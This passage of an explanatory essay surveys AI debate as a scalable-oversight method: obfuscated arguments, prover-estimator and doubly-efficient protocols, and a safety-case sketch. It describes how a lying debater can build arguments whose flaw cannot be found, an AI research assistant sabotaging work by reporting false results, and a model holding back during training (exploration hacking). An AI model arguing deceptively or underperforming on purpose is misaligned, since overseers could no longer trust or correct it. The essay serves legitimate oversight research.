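The judge can't solve this by rejecting long arguments on suspicion, because some true conclusions need them. When the honest debater gives a long and correct argument, the liar can say that it must contain a mistake somewhere. Whether the argument is correct or obfuscated, the judge sees something complicated, finds nothing wrong with the steps they check, and hears one debater insist that there is a flaw. A judge who accepts every argument that nobody has refuted will therefore accept obfuscated ones too.

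Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from cryptography. A fast test shows that the number has smaller factors without revealing what they are. A liar can deny this by picking a number *X* and claiming that there is no factor below *X* and none above it. The claim is split in two as in the counting game, but here the honest debater can't tell which half is false. If she always could, she would find a factor after about a thousand halvings, and nobody knows an efficient way to find one. Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would fool a judge, who could learn that testing for factors is much easier than finding them. They worry more about the physics debates, where they found no clear way to tell obfuscated arguments from honest ones.

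A debater can follow their recipe for such arguments without knowing where the flaw is. The debater chooses a supporting claim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. The claim must also help the debater's case and sound like something an honest debater would say. The debater argues for it, then supports it with further claims chosen the same way. If some of the claims turn out to be false, the debater has several false assumptions from which to argue for the wrong answer.

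Barnes and Christiano concluded that when debaters have limited computing power, a judge can essentially trust only conclusions that the debaters have the resources to verify. This excludes much of what experts know. A doctor who has seen many similar patients may be right to be 90% sure of a diagnosis, yet be unable to write out an argument that a layperson could check step by step. An honest debater who had to replace that experience with explicit reasoning might produce a long argument that even the doctor couldn't check for errors.

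### Writing out every step

One way to avoid the problem is to ban arguments that the debaters can't check in full, as *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* does (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024). One debater writes out all of its reasoning in steps that a person could judge. The other looks for a bad step, and people judge only the disputed part.

In the 100-step example, the honest opponent would predict what a person would say about each step and point out the one that fails. The liar with the RSA number could not give a full argument that there is no factor below *X*, because that argument would have to rule out an astronomical number of candidates.

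The protocol is "doubly efficient" because it saves work for both the honest debater and the human judges. If solving the problem takes *T* steps, the honest debater needs at most a constant multiple of *T* log *T* steps to win, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments stays the same however large *T* is. For a contract drafted by a model, people would read a fixed number of sentences whether it was ten pages long or a thousand. The proof also covers judges who don't always give the same answer to the same question.

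These guarantees require the models to predict human judgments accurately and to put their reasoning in a form that careful people could check. The doctor's intuition fails the second requirement. Writing everything out also gives up the advantage of the counting game, where Alice and Bob could settle a question about a million numbers by arguing about 20 ranges.

### Asking for probabilities instead of a flaw

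Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, try to keep that advantage by changing the opponent's job. Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each is to be true, alone and in combination with the others, rather than find the false one. Alice then picks a claim whose probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. She breaks that claim down, and they continue until they reach one that a person can judge.

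Alice's reward in the last round is

(1 if the claim is true, otherwise 0) − Bob's probability

if she said that the probability was too low, and the negative of this if she said that it was too high. Bob gets the opposite. Earlier rounds work similarly, except that they compare Bob's probability for a claim with what his later estimates imply about it.

Suppose Alice's argument has ten parts and exactly one is false, but nobody can tell which. Bob says that each part is 90% likely to be true and that one of them must be false, so the argument fails. If Alice picks a part at random and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 one time out of ten, so on average she gains nothing. An obfuscated argument no longer helps her, because to come out ahead she has to know something that isn't reflected in Bob's probabilities.

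The main theorem shows that Bob can do this without knowing the truth. He needs only probabilities that Alice can't distinguish from the truth, and he can find them with a limited amount of extra computation. That amount rises steeply with the number of parts, *q*, because it includes a factor of *q* × 2³ᑫ, which is 128 for two parts and over ten billion for ten. Alice therefore has to split a large claim into a few parts at a time, over many rounds.

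The protocol also makes life harder for an honest Alice, since Bob can give low probabilities to many true claims at once. The theorem guarantees that she wins only if her argument is *stable*, meaning that small doubts about its parts don't add up to a large doubt about its conclusion. If each part has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong, then

chance that the conclusion changes ≤ *ρ* × *ε*

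and a small *ρ* means a robust argument. Say that 40 of 60 studies find that a drug works. Ten of those 40 would have to collapse before the majority was gone, which makes *ρ* equal to 4. If each study has a 1% chance of being badly flawed, the chance of losing the majority is at most 4%, even if the flaws are related. In a chain of 100 steps that all have to hold, *ρ* is 100, and the same 1% doubt about each step could sink the whole argument.

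The theorem therefore helps least with the kind of argument that caused the problem. It guarantees an honest Alice an average reward of at least 1/*ρ*ᵈ⁺¹, where *d* is the number of levels in the argument. With 20 levels of halving, as in the counting game, *ρ* is 2 and the guarantee is about one two-millionth of a point. In real training, random noise would probably drown out a reward that small. An honest Bob can still defeat an unstable argument if it is false, but Alice may lose with one even if it is true, so people would miss some correct answers rather than accept false ones.

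The first version of the paper defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong. Three researchers who found and fixed the error joined as authors, and the corrected version appeared in July 2026. Before the correction, Barnes had praised the technical work in a comment but said it shouldn't much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem.

### When the debaters have to learn the judge's standards

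These proofs describe debaters who already know how to play well against a given judge. In training, models have to learn what the judge accepts from its verdicts, one at a time. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) study this problem in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*. They also think an AI's main advantage over people is more likely to come from having learned things about the world that people haven't than from raw computation, which is what the complexity results assume.

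In the paper's model, the debaters know a set of rules the judge might be following, but not which one the judge follows. A proposer answers each new question, the two debaters argue, and the judge's verdict gives them some information about the rule, but nobody tells them the correct answer. The paper constructs cases in which debaters who try to beat each other never learn to answer correctly, while debaters who cooperate learn after a fixed number of mistakes. A cooperating pair can choose arguments whose verdicts reveal the most about the judge, even when one of them would lose by making those arguments.

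A few wrong verdicts can also lead a learner to make many more mistakes. For any fixed number *d* above 1, there are problems on which the best learner makes at most *d* mistakes with a perfect judge, but a number proportional to *d* × *k* if the judge can err *k* times. In ordinary learning, where the learner is normally shown the correct labels, *k* wrong ones lead to only about *k* mistakes plus a smaller term. So even if a judge errs on only 1% of debates, a model trained on its verdicts could be wrong much more often than that.

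These are worst cases built to show what can happen, so we can't infer from them how often such cases would arise in real training. The result about cooperation also assumes that both models have the goal of learning the right answer, but debate is supposed to work even when one of them doesn't.

### Which assumptions are about the models

| Theory | What the models must be able to do | What else must be true |
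|---|---|---|
| Perfect play | Find the best argument, whatever the computation | The judge makes no mistakes on simple checks |
| Doubly-efficient debate | Write out reasoning that people could check, and predict human judgments | The full argument is short enough to write |
| Prover-estimator debate | Alice answers every part of her argument correctly, and Bob gives probabilities that she can't fault | The argument is stable, and people judge the last claim accurately |
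| Learning through debate | Work out the judge's standards from its verdicts | The judge rarely errs, and in some cases the debaters cooperate |

The theorems assume that models have these abilities, so they can't show that any language model does. Some of the tests described earlier give a hint. In doubly-efficient debate, the opponent has to find the one bad step in a long argument. At GPT-5's error rates on olympiad mathematics, it would wrongly object to about six sound steps in a 100-step argument with one flaw, and would miss the flaw about one time in five. Newer models probably do better, but they also have to check longer and subtler arguments.

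Something like an obfuscated argument has already appeared in experiments with language models. On one of Arcadia Alignment's programming problems, even the strongest critic couldn't find an input on which a faulty program failed. But such cases don't show how well a model could obfuscate if training rewarded it. In an online comment, Irving wrote that experiments since the original debate paper have been too weak to detect the problem, and that he hopes to see datasets designed to look for it. He also told the podcast 80,000 Hours in 2026 that models can't keep up an adversarial exchange for more than a couple of turns before their accuracy drops sharply, whereas people can debate for hours. A debate that short gives neither side much chance to build an argument with hundreds of parts.

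### A safety case built on debate

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, ask what a developer would have to show before relying on debate. A *safety case* sets out the reasons and evidence for believing that a system won't cause serious harm where it is used. Theirs concerns an AI that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. It has four main claims:

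1. Training has produced debaters that play about as well as they can, so that neither could gain much by playing differently.
2. Debaters that play this well give wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. Further training during use keeps that share small.
4. The setting can tolerate that many mistakes.

The first claim requires debaters that are skilled and don't hold back during training. A model might deliberately avoid certain strong arguments so that training never reinforces them, which the paper calls *exploration hacking*. Its performance would level off, and developers might think that it had reached its best. One proposed test is to stop training Alice and keep training Bob against her. If her reward barely falls, she probably wasn't holding back. The paper offers several ideas of this kind but says that nobody yet knows how to rule out exploration hacking reliably.

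The second claim depends on a debate protocol in which obfuscated arguments don't win. Buhl and colleagues had prover-estimator debate in mind, and asked for a proof that the chosen protocol works. The later correction to the main theorem about prover-estimator debate shows how much of the safety case could rest on a single definition. Buhl and colleagues also list problems that such a proof wouldn't solve. An experienced researcher's sense of which project is promising may be correct but impossible to justify step by step. A dishonest debater might also use a word in different senses in different parts of an argument. Cross-examination can expose this, but it isn't part of prover-estimator debate.

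For the fourth claim, the paper limits what the AI can do. The AI works in a datacenter with no outside connection for perhaps 12 hours, on a question that would take a person a week or two, and then sends back a report. The developers reset the datacenter afterwards. Another version of the model holds several debates about whether the report is accurate, and people use the report only if it passes all of them. Repeating the debate would catch some mistakes that a single debate misses by chance, but it wouldn't catch a flaw that no debater can find.

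Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can make a strong case along these lines yet. They are hopeful that better techniques could change this, and suggest combining the argument with independent evidence, such as tests of the model's behavior. Their sketch also doesn't cover settings where a few errors could be disastrous, because retraining a model after its first mistake doesn't help if that mistake is irreversible.

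### Whether anyone can solve this in time

At the ILIAD III conference in August 2026, Irving discussed scalable oversight in front of an audience with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI for more than two decades. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records the 90-minute exchange. Yudkowsky's opening position was that current human institutions, or any that closely resemble them, more or less cannot align superintelligent AI. Irving, now chief scientist of a new research organization called Resolution, signaled that he strongly disagreed.

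Irving disagrees without being confident in today's methods. In his 80,000 Hours interview, he said that there is no good solution to obfuscated arguments, and that the problem could affect any method in which AI systems help supervise other AI systems, not only debate. He added that nobody can currently prove, even in a simplified setting, that such supervision would keep working as models become superintelligent. He hopes that theory and small experiments can identify obstacles like this one early and show which training methods overcome them. Resolution is pursuing several lines of research at once because he doesn't know which will succeed.

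Yudkowsky's claim is about institutions as well as technical difficulty, so a better debate protocol could refute it only if companies also used the protocol. Irving expects that the methods that work may be slower and more expensive than those that don't, and that companies racing each other would find it hard to adopt them. He thinks even a little coordination by governments could be decisive, and that it is already time to slow down.
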